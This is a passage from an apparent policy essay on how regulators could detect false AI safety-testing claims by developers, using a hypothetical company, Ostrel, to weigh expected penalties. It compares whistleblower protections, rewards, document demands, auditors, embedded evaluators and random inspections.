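Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed more frauds than any other single group, but still only about one in six. Short sellers and analysts together exposed more than a quarter, but they would have far less reason to study a privately owned developer. Journalists mattered more in the biggest scandals, and the media's share rose to 24% when cases were weighted by the size of fines and settlements. Journalists who broke these stories also tended to have better careers afterwards than comparable colleagues. A false safety report from a famous AI company would be a similarly attractive story.

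The study covers only frauds that somebody discovered, so it can't show how many stayed hidden. Financial fraud is also more likely than a skipped safety test to be discovered eventually, because the company may run out of money. A skipped test may have no visible consequence for years, or ever. Complaints would therefore probably expose a smaller share of false safety claims than of false accounts.

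### What a false claim would cost Ostrel

A company deciding whether to break a rule can estimate the penalty it should expect:

expected penalty = chance of a complaint × chance that the evidence suffices once somebody complains × fine

Suppose Ostrel falsely reports that outsiders tested its newest model, and saves $3 million by skipping the test. Assume a 10% chance that somebody complains and a 30% chance that a complaint leads to proof. With a fine of $1 million, California's maximum for one violation, the expected penalty is 0.10 × 0.30 × $1 million, or $30,000. If Ostrel had published no report, both chances might be 95%, and the expected penalty would be about $900,000.

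A $1 million fine wouldn't deter this lie even if the authority caught every liar. The next table uses a fine equal to the EU's maximum of 3% of turnover, which is $60 million for Ostrel. All the probabilities are assumptions.

| Arrangement | Chance of a complaint | Chance that evidence suffices | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints alone | 10% | 30% | $1.8 million |
| Authority can demand test records | 10% | 80% | $4.8 million |
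| Rewards for employees | 25% | 30% | $4.5 million |
| Both | 25% | 80% | $12 million |

If enforcement relies only on complaints, Ostrel still gains by lying. Either improvement makes lying unprofitable, and making both has a much larger effect than making just one because the chances multiply.

The formula leaves out lost customers, bad press and employees who resign in disgust, which could cost Ostrel more than the fine. It also assumes that the authority fines every developer it can prove guilty. The Food and Drug Administration can find overdue clinical trials in its own registry without a complaint, yet it had collected no fines by April 2026. If an AI authority acted on only half the cases it could prove, every figure in the table would halve.

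### How much a complainant should have to prove

The 30% chance depends partly on how the law divides the burden of proof. The EU lobbying register requires complainants to show a reasonable probability of a breach, and an outsider would struggle to meet even that standard if the breach was a skipped test.

A better rule would set one standard for opening an inquiry and a higher one for imposing a fine. The complainant would identify the statement and give a reason to doubt it. Ostrel would then have to send the authority the test's date, the evaluator's name and the results. If the accusation were false, Ostrel could answer it in an afternoon. If Ostrel had kept no records, that should be a violation in itself, since otherwise it could avoid a fine by deleting them.

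Developers could object that this makes them prove their innocence, though Ostrel would only have to support a claim it had already made to the public. The objection is stronger when somebody accuses Ostrel of hiding an incident, because no single document can prove that nothing happened. The authority would then have to examine logs or question staff, and it should probably ask for somewhat better evidence before doing so.

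#### Complaints from rivals

Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, points out that the people who raise fire alarms are by definition affected by the decision, so officials can't always believe them. She draws on a model by Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins in which a report can be credible if the person making it has made some sacrifice, would suffer for lying, or is known to want the same outcome as the officials.

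An employee who risks a job by complaining meets the first condition. A rival developer may meet the second, since it has relevant expertise and will have to deal with the authority again. But a rival that complains anonymously does not risk its reputation. The authority could accept anonymous complaints from employees and require companies to sign theirs, although a rival might still persuade a friendly ex-employee to complain on its behalf.

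Malicious complaints could do serious damage if one were enough to stop a product launch, or if the complainant could read the accused company's files. An authority can avoid both problems by letting the launch go ahead while it investigates and by not sharing the files with the complainant. A more common problem may be that developers don't make justified complaints, because in an industry of about a dozen companies with similar habits, a developer that accuses another of exaggerating its tests invites questions about its own tests.

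#### Retaliation against employees

In the fraud study, 82% of the employee whistleblowers whose names became public said that they were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. More than a third of all the employee whistleblowers concealed their identity, which would be difficult in an AI company if only four people knew that a test never took place.

AI companies have also had an unusual hold over their staff through equity. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In January 2026, it fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing was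 unrelated to her objections, and Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody can prove such a firing was retaliation.

A more recent dispute involved employees' contact with the outside evaluators who test models. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, which would make a complaint less likely.

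### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it improves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from retaliation | Chance of a complaint | The employee may still lose a career |
| Rewards | Chance of a complaint | A share of a small fine is a small reward |
| Power to demand documents | Chance that evidence suffices | Somebody must raise a suspicion first |
| Random checks | Both chances | Needs skilled staff |
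| Outside auditors | Both chances | The developer chooses and pays them |
| Embedded evaluators | Both chances | Their contracts may keep them quiet |

Protection seems necessary but not sufficient. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the protection Congress gave employees after the Enron scandal had any effect, though their data end only about two years after the law passed. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would at least close one gap: ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worry AI researchers aren't illegal. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill would also protect people who report that a company failed to respond properly to a specific danger. It covers current employees, former employees and independent contractors. Senator Chuck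 Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate in late September, but it was still pending in early November.

The evidence for rewards is better. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Such cases are common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of healthcare frauds in the study and 14% of frauds in other industries. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for regulation and how hierarchical each industry was. Healthcare also had a smaller share of frivolous lawsuits, which is some evidence that rewards need not lead to many bad complaints.

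An AI law couldn't simply copy the percentages, because a reward of 15% to 30% of a $1 million fine would be $150,000 to $300,000, far less than the equity Kokotajlo put at risk. The same share of a $60 million fine would be $9 million to $18 million. States with low maximum fines would have to pay a fixed reward from another source, such as the fees they charge developers.

A power to demand documents requires few resources and lets a regulator obtain evidence that a complaint lacks. The EU's AI Office has this power, while New York's law doesn't expressly give it to the state's AI office.

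In the fraud study, half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost that client, compared with about 15% of those whose client's fraud came out some other way. Auditors who exposed fraud also didn't win significantly more new business afterwards. Yet auditors' share of detections rose from 6% to 24% after a 2002 standard gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. Enron's auditor collapsed in the same period, so the standard may not explain the whole increase. Still, a law that requires audits, as Illinois's does, should explicitly require auditors to look for false statements. It could also bar a developer from replacing an auditor soon after a bad report.

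### Embedded evaluators

*Embedded evaluators* are outside experts who work inside a developer instead of testing its finished models from a distance. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic promises them access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch training, talk to staff and study how the company builds and deploys models. An evaluator with that access could discover within days that Ostrel had never run a test it described. Unlike an employee, the evaluator would have no career at Ostrel to lose by reporting it.

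An evaluator that complains could lose its contract, because OpenAI and Anthropic choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's first evaluator is Faculty, an AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and it already has a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing trials with non-profits that would pay for their own work.

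The companies and evaluators have also argued over what evaluators may publish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI made a similar promise. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions. It lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek approval over whole reports, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

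Companies reasonably worry about trade secrets, because an evaluator might later work for a competitor. One precaution under discussion is to have the developer's staff observe the evaluators at work. That could protect secrets, but an employee who wanted to mention a hidden incident would be unlikely to do it in front of a manager's representative.

Enforcement depends less on whether evaluators may publish their findings than on whether they may report them to the authority. A contract that Reuters saw can bar a testing firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. A law could override such terms for confidential reports to officials, much as the FRONTIER Act would require licensed assessors to report to the developer and the government simultaneously. Officials could then learn of Ostrel's breaches without its secrets reaching competitors. Without such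 a law, embedding evaluators is a voluntary arrangement that the developer can end.

### Inspecting every developer

McCubbins and Schwartz's argument that relying on complaints saves overseers time and effort is weakest when there are few companies to watch. Congress couldn't examine every decision of every agency, but an authority could inspect every frontier developer and use complaints as extra leads.

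Checking developers' claims about tests, security or outside assessment would take roughly eleven full-time staff. This assumes that twelve developers each make 20 checkable claims a year and that each claim takes one person two weeks to check, so all 240 would take 480 weeks of work. At $300,000 each per year, the staff would cost $3.3 million a year, or $275,000 per developer.

Random checks would need even fewer people. Three inspectors could check about a quarter of the claims, and no developer would know in advance which ones. If inspectors had an 80% chance of proving that a false claim was false once they checked it, and the fine were $60 million, Ostrel's expected penalty would be $12 million. That equals the best result in the earlier table without requiring anyone to risk their job.

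Recruiting these people would be harder than paying for them. They would need to read test code, understand security logs and recognise a test designed to be easy, and the developers hire people with the same skills. The science of evaluation is also immature. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to draw conclusions from test results about situations outside the test. Anka Reuel of Stanford adds that results become less reliable as evaluators move from single models to groups of AI agents. Because of these limits, an inspector would find it much easier to establish whether Ostrel ran the test it described, and got the results it reported, than to decide whether a model was safe.

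This kind of inspection still wouldn't work for hidden incidents, because there would be no published claim to check. Inspectors could examine how a developer monitors its models and sample some logs, but they couldn't read the records of every test run, since there may be billions. An employee could save them months by telling them which week to look at.

Inspectors also can't visit a company they don't know about, such as an unregistered start-up that uses its frontier model only in-house. If the start-up hid an incident, an employee's report might be the only way for a state to learn that the model existed.
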